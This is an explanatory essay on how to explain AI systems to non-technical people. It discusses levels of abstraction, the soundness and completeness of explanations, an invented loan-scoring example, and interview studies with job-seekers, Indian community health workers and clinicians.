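# Explaining AI systems to non-technical people: levels of abstraction and how to test them

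## What does it mean to explain an AI system at a level of abstraction?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, an explanation is an account of how or why a system arrived at an output, such as a credit score, a medical risk estimate or a paragraph of advice. Every explanation includes some details and leaves out others. An explanation of a credit-scoring system might describe what the bank uses it for, the data that go into it, or the arithmetic that turns the data into a score. These descriptions can all be true, but they differ in their level of abstraction, meaning the kind of description they give. The levels range from what the system is for down to how a computer carries out each step.

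A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. In machine learning, developers choose the general form of the procedure and a learning method, and a computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. A feature is one piece of information the model uses, such as an applicant's annual income. A decision rule attaches an action to the output, such as "refuse the loan if the estimated risk is above 0.7". The model and the rule can come from different people. For example, a software firm may supply the risk estimate while the bank picks the cut-off.

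*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) classes simple weighted sums and decision trees as white-box models because a person can trace how each input contributes to the result. Deep neural networks are black-box models, since even someone who has the full mathematical formula may be unable to see why the model produced a particular output. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, because a decision tree with enough branches is also too complex for a person to follow.

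Most of the people who need an explanation have no technical training. Some are practitioners, such as nurses, caseworkers and loan officers, who use the system's output in their work. Others are affected people, whom the system helps to make decisions about. Community members live where a system is used and have a stake in it even if it has never scored them, such as residents of a district where lenders reject most mortgage applications. Bello and colleagues collected the audiences named in earlier papers and separated developers, owners, regulators and domain experts, but grouped lay users, patients and bank customers together as "end-users and society". That last group is too broad for most purposes, because someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it has little in common with a neighbour who wonders whether the bank should use the system at all.

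One explanation rarely serves everyone, because people lack different pieces of knowledge. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) illustrates this with a system that predicts loan risk. It uses Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for explaining it. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. A bank teller who does not know that the date of birth must be entered as year, month, day cannot operate the system. A back-office employee who does not know that 0.794 means high risk cannot use its output. The applicant needs to know which factors contributed to the result, and a regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. A single document that covered all these needs would be long, and most of it would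 be useless to any one reader.

### Where the idea of levels comes from

Zednik sorts these needs with a scheme from the study of vision. David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system answers questions at three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers the intermediate steps it uses to do this. The implementational level covers the physical components that carry out those steps.

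Questions about what a system does are easy to confuse with questions about why it does it. Zednik answers a what-question by giving the function, *f*, that takes the system's input states to its output states. For example, *f* gives a risk value of 0.794 for a particular income, date of birth and home address. A why-question concerns whether *f* tracks *f′*, a regularity in the world such as the connection between people's incomes and whether they repay loans. Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but it had learned to detect the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A complete description of what the network did would have contained no error, but someone relying on it could still have fired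 on the wrong tank.

Zednik then assigns questions to roles. Operators, who enter data and receive results, mostly need the "what". People who use the output to make decisions, people who audit the system and people it makes decisions about all need the "why". Developers need the "how" and sometimes the "where". There are exceptions, such as an applicant who wants to know which country the server processing their personal data is in. Most audiences therefore gain little from "looking inside" a black box and instead need to know what the system's numbers stand for, such as incomes and repayments.

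This is a useful starting point, though Zednik derives it from job descriptions, without asking anyone. Zednik also limits applicants to why-questions partly because the personal data belong to the applicant and the internal data structures belong to the company. That argument is about what applicants are entitled to know, which can differ from what would help them. Zednik notes that a wrongly formatted date of birth may inflate a risk value, and that an operator with a fine-grained description of inputs and outputs can catch the mistake. The applicant, who may lose the loan because of it, cannot catch it if they learn only which facts about people tend to predict default.

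Engineers, too, sometimes learn more from a higher level of abstraction than from the lowest one. Zednik argues that individual parameter values seldom explain much. For example, a loan system might combine its inputs into learned categories, including one that roughly matches the everyday word "foolhardy", and use that category to rate someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as risky. A developer who wants to fix this needs to know about the category, because the thousands of parameter values that implement it are of little help.

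Computer science already had its own theory of levels. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) starts from the usual levels for describing a computer, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs. Programmers work at the program level, which Newell called the symbol level, without knowing the circuits. Each level has its own laws and can also be reduced to the level below it. Newell proposed adding a knowledge level on top, which describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. Its single law is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. People predict one another this way without any theory of the brain, as when someone says, "He'll fix it, he knows about cars." The data structures and procedures that encode a system's knowledge belong to the symbol level.

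Newell warned that every level is an approximation, so a fault at a lower level can produce behaviour that makes no sense in the terms of the level above. Newell also denied that system levels are merely levels of abstraction, because a system that has a description at one level may not have one at the next level up. Most arbitrary arrangements of circuitry, for example, compute nothing. An explanation in terms of goals and knowledge can therefore be the wrong kind of explanation for a system. Saying "the system wanted to protect the bank from bad debts" suggests that the system weighs its options, but a scoring formula doesn't weigh options or have goals, and the goal here is the bank's.

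In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to this theory, people who see a number store it in several forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact figure. The gist is what the number means in context, often as crude as "some risk" or "practically none". People prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes the distinction they need.

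Broniatowski describes a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats and coughs. For one patient, it estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a bacterial infection and recommends no prescription. One way to account for this is to list the symptoms, multiply each by its coefficient and show that the sum comes to that figure. Another is to point out that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient, could cause unpleasant side effects and, through resistance, could harm others. Broniatowski calls the list of coefficients an explanation and the statement of what it means an interpretation. In ordinary use, "explanation" covers both.

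The same report connects gist to levels through an abstraction hierarchy, a tool the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed while working with technical experts on complex systems such as nuclear power plants. For a loan system, the top level is the functional purpose, which is to recommend loans. Below it are the determination of a credit score, the neural network that produces the score, the computation, and the workstation and its storage. Asking "how?" moves one level down, and asking "why?" moves one level up. Broniatowski insists that abstraction is more than simplification, because the reader adds background knowledge. For example, "you have no rental history" is short, but it is meaningful only to someone who knows why landlords care about rental history.

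There is some evidence that making sense of an output is separate from knowing how it was produced. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski asked people to try prototype tools for building models and rate the experience. Among the 43 who finished at least one test, answers about whether the results made sense grouped together statistically, apart from answers about how the tool had produced its predictions, although the two sets of answers were somewhat correlated. The sample was small, the participants were data scientists and subject specialists, and they rated their own understanding rather than demonstrating it. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues later set out to measure the two separately in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), on the ground that people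 often conflate them.

All these accounts put purpose at the top and mechanism at the bottom, but they disagree about what a level is. Newell treats levels as real properties of computers, Zednik treats them as families of questions, and Broniatowski says they correspond to mental representations. This disagreement matters in practice because, if the level depends partly on what the reader already knows, nobody can determine how abstract an explanation is from the text alone. For example, "debt-to-income ratio" conveys the gist to a loan officer but is an unexplained technical term to many borrowers.

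### Four things that "level" can mean

In everyday use "a higher-level explanation" may mean a more abstract one, a shorter one, one about the system in general or a less exact one. An invented lender makes it possible to pull these apart. Suppose it scores applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 400 + 4 × income − 10 × debt + 5 × years of credit history − 30 × payments missed in the past two years

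The lender subtracts another 40 points from anyone who has both more than $12,000 of debt and at least one missed payment. It approves scores of 400 and above. An applicant, Rosa, earns $36,000, owes $15,000, has four years of credit history and has missed one payment. Her score is 400 + 144 − 150 + 20 − 30 − 40 = 344, so the lender rejects her.

The level of abstraction is the kind of description given, such as what the score is for, which features enter it, or what the formula is. The level of detail is how much the lender includes at a given level of abstraction. A ten-page statement of lending policy is highly abstract and very detailed, while "we subtracted 30 points for the missed payment" is concrete and brief. A writer can also choose more general or more specific words without changing the level of abstraction. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri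 and Guizzardi, 2023) proposes doing this with ontologies, which are formal maps of how concepts contain one another, as "person" contains "researcher", which contains "professor". Similarly, the lender could write "credit-card balance" for one reader and "debt" for another.

An explanation's scope is separate from its level of abstraction. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers how the system behaves in general. A claim that is true of one decision can be false of the system as a whole. Rosa's missed payment lowered her score by 70 points because it also triggered the joint penalty, but an applicant with $5,000 of debt would lose 30 points for the same lapse. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter warn in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) that local models can give false assurance because they hold only for one segment of the model being explained.

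The relation between an explanation and the real system has two sides, soundness and completeness. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes these terms from formal logic and reports an experiment that varied both in explanations of a music recommender. Soundness is the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), so describing a simpler model than the one in use lowers it. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the underlying system ("the whole truth"), and it falls when the explanation covers only part of the real reasoning.

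Suppose the lender writes to Rosa, "Your debt and your missed payment counted against you." This explanation is sound because it is true of the formula, but it is far from complete because it omits income, credit history and the cut-off. Suppose the lender instead writes, "We refuse anyone who has more than $12,000 of debt and a recent missed payment." This sounds more informative and gives the right answer for Rosa and many applicants like her, but the lender has no such rule. Somebody with Rosa's record and an income of $60,000 would score 440 and get the loan. The second explanation has low soundness because it describes a stand-in model, a simpler procedure that happens to agree with the real one for applicants like Rosa.

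Widely used explanation techniques rely on stand-ins of this type. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) feeds a black-box model many slight variations of one case, records the outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. People then use the weights to judge which features mattered. This explanation may be accurate enough near that case, but the black box does not compute that sum. A language model's fluent account of its own reasoning can also be unsound, and the reader has no formula to check it against.

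Completeness and detail overlap, but a lender could add a great deal of detail about debt (which accounts, which dates, what interest) without covering any more of the formula. Detail has even less to do with soundness, because a precise figure taken from a stand-in model still describes the wrong model.

### One refusal, described five ways

The five descriptions of Rosa's refusal are all sound, but they differ in scope. The statement of purpose, the list of data and the exact rule are global, since they hold for every applicant. The features that weighed most and the counterfactual are local, since they describe Rosa's case. The exact rule can also explain her case once the lender adds her figures.

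| Description | What the lender writes to Rosa |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | "We use an automated score to estimate how likely applicants are to repay, so that we lend where repayment is likely." |
| Data used | "The score used your income, your debts, the length of your credit history and your payments over the past two years." |
| Features that weighed most | "Your level of debt and a recent missed payment counted most against you." |
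| Counterfactual | "We would have approved this loan if your debts had been $12,000 or less." |
| Exact rule | The formula, the joint penalty, the cut-off of 400 and Rosa's own figures. |

Rosa can use the statement of purpose to judge the practice of automated scoring. She can object to it or ask for a human decision, and a community member who wants to argue about whether the lender should work this way may need little more to start. But Rosa learns nothing about her own case, since every applicant, approved or refused, could receive the same statement.

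The list of data lets her check the record and ask for a correction if she paid off a card last month or if the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name. Of the other descriptions, only the exact rule would also prompt her to check all four entries. She can also see what the list leaves out, such as her place of birth, but the listed features can still carry information about it, since a short credit history is common among recent immigrants. The list doesn't show whether each feature counted for or against her, or by how much.

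Once Rosa knows which features weighed most, she knows where to direct her effort, and a loan officer can check the answer against her file. But the order of the features can depend on whom she is compared with. A typical approved applicant who earns $45,000, owes $8,000, has nine years of credit history and has missed no payments scores 545, which is 201 points more than Rosa. Her larger debt accounts for 70 of those points, the missed payment for 30, the joint penalty for 40, her lower income for 36 and her shorter history for 25. Rosa also cannot tell from this list how much she would need to change. If she pays off $2,000 and applies again, her score rises to 364 and the lender still refuses her.

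The counterfactual gives Rosa a target of $12,000 in debt. At that level, the joint penalty and 30 points of ordinary deduction disappear, and her score reaches 414. It doesn't show her that other counterfactuals are equally true. Without the missed payment she would also have scored 414, and with an income of $50,000 she would have scored exactly 400. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, lists three purposes that earlier writers gave for counterfactual explanations: to show why a decision came out as it did, to provide grounds for contesting it and to identify changes that would reverse it. The debt version helps Rosa reverse the decision. The missed-payment version doesn't, because she cannot undo the past, but she needs it to contest the decision if the record is mistaken. Whoever chooses the counterfactual therefore affects which of these she can do. The debt version also doesn't guarantee that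 the formula will be the same in six months, or show that clearing $3,000 of debt would make her more likely to repay.

With the exact rule, Rosa can redo the sum, discover the joint penalty, work out every other counterfactual and predict the outcome for anyone else. It is the only one of the five that would let her detect a mistake in the arithmetic. To learn why the joint penalty is 40 points and not 10, or whether people with her record default more often, she would also need the lender's policy and past data. Using the rule also takes time and some comfort with numbers. The rule in this example is only a few lines long. In a neural network, the equivalent would be a list of perhaps millions of parameters, and Zednik points out that many such systems remain unpredictable even to someone who knows every value.

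The five levels don't follow a strict order. The features and the counterfactual can be worked out from the exact rule, but the purpose can't, because it depends on the lender. The counterfactual answers a different question from the list of heavily weighted features, without being more detailed. A reader who moves down the table gains some abilities but may lose others, which is a reason to doubt that any one level is best for Rosa, let alone for everyone.

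### Can a partly false explanation give real understanding?

The letters to Rosa in the table were all short and true. A black-box model often can't be explained both briefly and truthfully, so in practice the choice is frequently between explaining a simpler stand-in for the model and explaining nothing. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a stand-in can give anyone real understanding.

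*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) tries to answer the objection that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, while a simplified one must introduce some falsehood. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" and that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes at all. Part of the worry is that an explanation makes readers feel they understand the model without giving them a way to tell whether they do.

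The same complaint has a philosophical version. In the tradition that runs from Carl Hempel, a scientific explanation has to be factive, meaning that both the explanation and what it explains must be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that present AI explanations are too unlike the explanations philosophers of science have studied to belong to the same family. Páez proposes aiming directly at understanding, without first requiring a theory of what counts as an AI explanation.

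Defenders of simplification reply that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas particles never interact, yet pupils who learn it still come to understand something about why a balloon swells. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* extends this argument to AI, holding that rigour requires openly acknowledging the simplifications and continuing to test them against the real system. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik goes further about science in general, arguing that the burden is on those who insist on truth to show why it is philosophically important to set aside what departures from truth contribute to explanation.

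The analogy with physics is weaker than it looks, and Emily Sullivan's paper is the best guide to where it fails. Sullivan accepts that explanations can contain falsehoods and asks which ones do harm. The London Tube map, for example, harmlessly straightens the tunnels. Sullivan adopts as a working hypothesis a theory of idealization in which a good distortion changes only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can ignore the interactions between gas particles at low pressure and high temperature because they make almost no difference, and can check this by adding them back in. In contrast, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in 2021 that, to save computation, let deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres while deposits from farms travelled much further. The distance that road nitrogen travels mattered a great deal to the question people were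 asking, so the shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

Sullivan turns this into tests. One is to check whether the stand-in gives the same output as the black box for every input. Existing techniques fail this test; in a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best one agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not show why the black box gives its answers, because different procedures can give the same answers. Another test is to remove the features that the explanation leaves out as irrelevant, in every combination, and check that the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this.

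Rosa's case shows how demanding the second test is. Her letter mentions only debt and the missed payment, so a reasonable person would take it to mean that income and credit history did not matter. Checking this requires removing those features from the formula, which means putting other values in their place. With the typical approved applicant's income, Rosa scores 380 and is still refused. With only that applicant's credit history, she scores 369. With both, she scores 405 and the lender approves. The letter therefore fails the test, even though every statement in it is true. If removing income meant setting it to zero, the refusal would stand and the letter would pass, so the result also depends on a technical choice that no applicant would see.

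For non-technical readers, the most important difference from the gas law is the audience. Physicists know where the gas law is inaccurate and when to stop using it, but many readers of AI explanations don't know how machine learning works, so they can't tell where the explanation is simplified. *Explaining Explanations in AI* similarly distinguishes between experts, who can use approximate models to teach and to predict a system's behaviour within a limited range, and lay people, who can be misled when they are given those models as an account of how the system works. The stand-in rule about $12,000 and a missed payment would do Rosa little harm if she only wants a savings target. It would mislead an auditor checking whether the lender treats high earners more leniently, and it could also mislead Rosa into telling a better-paid friend with the same record not to bother applying.

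Some recent defenders of post-hoc explanations make a narrower claim for them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) claims only that they provide a weak form of what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of how the items in a domain connect. The connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, and a person can have some of this understanding without having an explanation. This position is defensible, and such understanding may be enough for a scientist exploring a model, but it offers less to an applicant who has asked why she was refused. Rosa could understand something about the lender's model by knowing that debt and refusal tend to go together in it, and still be wrong about her own case.

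Neither side can settle the matter for lay readers by argument alone, because much of it depends on what people infer from a simplified account. Sullivan's standard for success requires, among other things, that users recognise the limited scope of the explanation they have received, and we can find out whether they do by asking them.

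## What do practitioners and affected people ask, and how do they read the answers?

Zednik inferred what each audience needs to know from its role. A more direct method is to let people ask their own questions about a system, answer them, and watch what they do with the answers. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues did this in *Information That Matters* (2024), through German-language interviews with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI.

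### What people ask when they choose the questions

Twelve of the participants discussed the AMS algorithm, which a private company developed between 2015 and 2021 for Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice. It used features such as age, education and nationality to predict a job-seeker's chances of finding work, and counsellors would have consulted the prediction when choosing what support to offer. It never went into regular use, and privacy objections halted it in 2021. The other twelve discussed a health wristband for older people. It raises an alarm when the wearer falls and records sleep, movement and eating so that a care organisation can monitor the wearer remotely. Both groups included practitioners and affected people. Personnel counsellors and current or former job-seekers discussed the algorithm, while care workers, a doctor, retired people and relatives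 discussed the wristband.

Each participant imagined taking part in a small citizens' referendum on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they had 30 minutes to question one of the researchers, who answered aloud from prepared material. For the first 15 minutes they asked whatever came to mind. The researcher then gave them a shortened copy of the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical questions about AI systems published by Q. Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller in 2020, which they could use to ask further questions. Eleven of the twelve voted for the wristband. Five voted for the algorithm, six voted against it, and one declined to vote on it because they worried about how the study's results would be used.

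Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four categories and turned them into a question bank for novices.

| Category | Typical questions | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is it for? Who is responsible for it? What will happen once it is in use? | 69 |
| Usage | How do you operate it? How will it affect dealings between counsellor and job-seeker? | 89 |
| Data | Where do the training data come from? Are they safe? | 43 |
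| Specifications | Which features does it consider? What mistakes does it make? How does it learn? | 187 |

(The counts for the separate kinds of context question add up to 78, so the totals are best treated as rough.)

Before they saw Liao's list of questions, participants asked more about what the system was for and how it would work in practice than about its technical specifications or data. Specifications drew the most questions overall, but many of those, and most of the questions about data, came only after participants saw the list, and they read some of them out word for word. Participants also asked 31 questions about features, most of them before seeing the list and nearly all about the employment algorithm. They asked about errors and limitations without prompting too. One care worker wanted to know how quickly someone could tell the wristband that an apparent fall was a false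 alarm.

Liao and colleagues had collected their questions from AI developers and designers. The questions that the two banks share all concern data or specifications. The novices added the questions about context and usage, probably because people who build a system already know why it exists and who ordered it. The novices also had trouble with some of the borrowed questions. One job-seeker did not understand "trained" in the question about what data the system was trained on, and asked, "That's just an input, isn't it?" A glossary would not have helped much, because the job-seeker was missing the idea as well as the word.

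The two systems drew different questions. Of the 31 questions about how to operate the system, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether you can shower with it. Participants who discussed the algorithm asked more about the intention behind it, how the employment service would introduce it, and whether a counsellor would still get to know the jobseeker. Schmude and colleagues think this difference is related to risk, because people who think a system is risky want to know why an institution is deploying it, while people who think it is safe want to know how it works. They may well be right, but the two cases also differed in the institution behind the system, the age of the participants, and whether there was a device to wear and charge, so we can't tell from the interviews whether risk explains the difference.

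Schmude and colleagues use three "stances" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the kind of answer a person wants. An alarm clock buzzes because a circuit closed (mechanical), because it is built to wake its owner at a set time (design), or because the owner wants enough time before work (intentional). These stances are close to levels of abstraction. Participants seldom took the mechanical stance until they had seen Liao's list. When they took the intentional stance, they mostly asked about the aims of the employment service, which avoids the mistake of attributing goals to a formula.

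The stance behind a question isn't always clear from its wording. One participant asked how large the sample of training data was, while another said they assumed it was large enough. The sample size would answer the first participant, but the second also needs to know what the sample has to be large enough for. Asking why the person wants to know is often the quickest way to find the right level.

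Explaining an institution's intentions is harder than explaining a formula. Schmude and colleagues point out that institutions often don't disclose their real reasons for deploying a system, and that anyone who describes those reasons has to interpret the values involved. The statement of purpose in a refusal letter is the lender's own account, and the applicant can't check it as she could check a calculation.

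Only six of the questions asked how the system would handle a particular case. People may want local explanations more often than this suggests, because the participants were voting on a system that had not scored any of them. Someone who has just lost a loan, as Rosa did, is likely to ask about her own file first. The novice bank is therefore a better guide for writing a public notice about a system than for writing a letter about one decision.

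### What the answers did

Some answers changed people's minds because they showed what a feature stood for. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the employment algorithm. The researcher replied that it described how many jobs were available, but also stood in for where the job-seeker lived. The counsellor called this "quite discriminatory". An accurate list of the data used would have included "regional labour market", but most readers would have passed over it.

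Participants rated the system's risks and benefits before and after the questions. Ratings of the wristband hardly changed, but ratings of the algorithm changed a lot, in different directions for different people. One counsellor ended up thinking the algorithm could save the state money, while another felt that it left out what the job-seeker wanted to do next.

Their ratings of their own understanding were less informative. Only four of the 24 said at the start that they did not understand the system well. After half an hour of answers, four rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, while nine felt more confident about their vote. One job-seeker had probably learned something but gave a lower rating, explaining, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A retired participant who claimed to understand the wristband well cited television programmes about AI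 as a reason.

Several people felt that something was missing but could not say what, which is a problem for any method that relies on people to ask questions. Others wanted a verdict more than an explanation. The job-seeker who had realised how little they understood asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Most of us rely on someone else's judgement in this way with doctors, but it only works if the other person is informed and on our side. Schmude and colleagues suggest explaining systems to groups, who could for instance work through a set of cards together, and offering explanations through organisations that already advise people on money and legal problems. A few participants didn't expect to care how the system worked even if it judged them, in one case because they thought it served the job agency's interests and not their own.

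### The same facts as text, conversation and interactive chart

A year earlier, the same research group had given people a complete explanation and watched how they used it. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office. Everyone saw a flowchart that followed an invented job-seeker, Hannah, through the AMS algorithm.

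The algorithm compares Hannah with a "standard group" of young men with secondary education. Each difference between her and this group has a weight, and the algorithm adds up the weights. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts the sum into her chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months. A similar model estimates her chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years. Simple rules then place her in a high, medium or low group, and an employee confirms or corrects the result. People in the high group get less support because the service expects them to find work quickly. People in the medium group get the regular measures, and the service refers people in the low group to another facility.

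Ten participants read written comments on the flowchart, ten heard a researcher talk them through it and could interrupt, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All three groups received the same information. With the flowchart no longer visible, participants then judged the fairness of three decisions, described how the algorithm would treat a new job-seeker, and said why it had ranked a woman with caring duties below a similar man without them.

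The researchers coded the answers with a scheme from education that lists six ways to show understanding: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathising and reflecting on oneself. Nobody used all six, though some combined four in one answer. People who had read the written version struggled most. A 24-year-old car mechanic began "they simply take the data and..." and gave up, but thought the classification fair because it matched their own guess. Another mechanic of about the same age, who had heard the explanation in conversation, weighed the job-seeker's problems against the state of the labour market and criticised both the algorithm and the employee. Of the 20 people who did not get the written version, only one would have preferred it.

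The groups were not alike, so the results don't establish that conversation works better than text. The conversation group included three people listed as job-seeking, and the text group included none. Schmude and colleagues found that job-seekers were more inclined to respond with empathy, which the conversation group also showed more of. That group also talked more, which gave the researchers more to code. Its members seldom asked more than four or five factual questions, mostly to confirm what was already on the chart, so extra information is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that talking put participants at ease, which is plausible. Some of the trouble with text was remembering it, and a person who receives a letter can reread it.

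Following the flowchart was not enough to judge the system. Several participants refused to call the algorithm fair or unfair, often because they thought an objective procedure could be neither, although somebody had chosen young men as the standard group. Another participant asked whether women automatically got fewer points. Being a woman did lower the predicted chance of finding work. In theory, a lower chance could bring more support, but critics argued that in practice the treatment could be harmful. To judge this, a person has to know how the employment service uses the score, and the formula alone does not include that information.

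### When a picture of the model looks like a picture of the patient

Twenty-two of these 30 participants had university degrees. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, who had much less schooling and more at stake in reading an explanation correctly. The workers, all women, have a few weeks of medical training and visit families at home. They had 14 years' experience on average, 28 had at most a high-school education, and most had never heard of AI.

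The health workers photographed a yellow-painted baby doll with a tablet, and an app appeared to diagnose jaundice and explain the result. The researchers had chosen the results beforehand, and no model was running. The explanations imitated two common techniques, LIME and SHAP (SHAP gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the output up or down). In a photograph the features are patches of the image, so the app marked the parts of the doll's body that had supposedly mattered most. Yellow hands and feet indicated severe jaundice, because the yellowing reaches them last, while a yellow torso and limbs indicated a moderate case. All of the women struggled with these displays.

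| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some health workers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow patches on the body | These areas counted most towards the prediction | These parts of the baby have jaundice |
| A bar shading from grey to yellow | A scale of importance | The child has jaundice in three parts out of four |
| The photograph beside marked copies of it | One baby, with the evidence for each level of severity | Several babies, or one who falls ill, recovers and relapses |
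| "95% confidence" | How sure the app is of its prediction | A body temperature of 95 degrees Fahrenheit |
| Pictures of different sizes | Smaller means less confidence | Children of different ages |
| −0.000010 on a number line | A tiny negative contribution | 10 |

Only one of the 35 made good use of the colour bar. The yellow patches caused a deeper problem, because the wrong reading fitted the picture just as well as the right one. The women knew that jaundice affects the whole body and said so when the screen was not in front of them, but when it was, they talked about one part having more jaundice than another. They mistook a description of the model for a description of the baby. Rosa could make the same mistake with her letter if she read "your debt counted against you" as a finding about how likely she was to repay, when it only describes what the formula did.

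The researchers kept changing the displays during the study. Staff at a local partner organisation had already warned them that red means danger in Indian public health messages, so they had replaced it with grey in the LIME display and yellow in the SHAP display. But the health workers took green to mean safe, yellow to mean a warning, and grey or blue to mean a lack of blood. A pink version avoided these associations, but the women took darker pink to mean worse jaundice. Adding written labels to the original photograph, changing the picture sizes and giving confidence in words or percentages helped little.

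Removing colour helped somewhat. In one version the app circled the important areas, with a sentence beside them saying that these parts of the body contributed more to the prediction. A few women then began to read the display correctly, and one explained that the circled parts were "playing a larger role" in identifying the jaundice, but most still took the circles for symptoms. Okolo and colleagues say in their discussion that removing colour "drastically improved" understanding, which is a stronger claim than their findings support. The women also rarely read any text except the diagnosis until an interviewer asked them to, so the labelled version might help less when a health worker uses it alone in a village.

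Most of the women treated the app like a thermometer, which gives a reading without reasons. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves. Because the nearest Hindi word for "predicted" also means "prophecy", one woman concluded that the app's answer was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. A cautious designer would want roughly this response.

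Even so, the women strongly wanted explanations. They hoped to learn more about diagnosis, win families' trust and have something to pass on to them, though one worried that too much detail would frighten people. They were also clear that it would help more to hear which symptoms had led to the diagnosis. Symptoms are a higher level of abstraction than highlighted patches of a photograph, and a mother would understand them. But the explanation would also have to be true of the model. If the model had responded to patches of colour without representing anything like a symptom, a list of symptoms would be easier to read but less sound than the highlighted patches.

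### Where audiences differ

Experts and lay people understand algorithms differently. For *It's Just a Recipe?*, Ngo and Krämer (2021) interviewed ten experts and eleven lay users, had them draw as well as talk, and held a discussion with three experts. Both groups thought of an algorithm as a sequence of actions. The experts also saw it as a process for reaching decisions and knew that its behaviour depends on where it is used. The lay users thought of it as a kind of intelligence or a way of organising data, and concentrated on what they could see and touch. Ngo and Krämer conclude that explanations for users could describe a system's limits and how it depends on context. Experts already have that knowledge, so an explanation they find complete can leave out something a lay reader badly needs.

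*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) re-examines interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. This difference is a practical problem because AI experts often write the explanations.

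Clinicians also differ in how much explanation they want. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with nurses and doctors. Six participants said that the need for an explanation depends on how complicated the patient or the decision is. One nurse thought that a suggestion about which bed to use needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which a doctor might confuse with another lung disease. Two participants thought that the need also depends on experience, and a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more. A hospital might therefore sensibly explain one system in a line and another in a page, or give the page only to junior staff.

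Patients may lean towards a different kind of explanation from their doctors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. This makes sense, because a counterfactual tells a patient what would have to change. However, "The system would have rated you low-risk if your blood pressure had been lower" describes only the system's output, and a patient could easily take it for a promise about what lowering their blood pressure will do. A physician has the background to spot the difference. The explanation patients like best could therefore be the one they are most likely to over-read,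 although measuring satisfaction doesn't show whether they do.

### What people prefer and what works

Interviews are very good at finding problems that designers did not foresee. Nobody planning the jaundice app expected a health worker to read a confidence level as a temperature, and one such reading is enough to show that the display can fail. The interviews don't show how often it would fail, because the participants came through one partner organisation in one region and saw different versions of the display as the researchers revised it.

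What people ask for also depends on the interview. Schmude's novices asked far more technical questions once they had a list of them, and they asked as voters, face to face with a researcher who knew the answers. The findings also depend on the analyst's interests. The Dutch interviews were originally about what information people needed. When Mingels and Penders reread them with responsibility in mind, they found that clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions and had little support for dealing with errors, problems that better-worded explanations would not solve.

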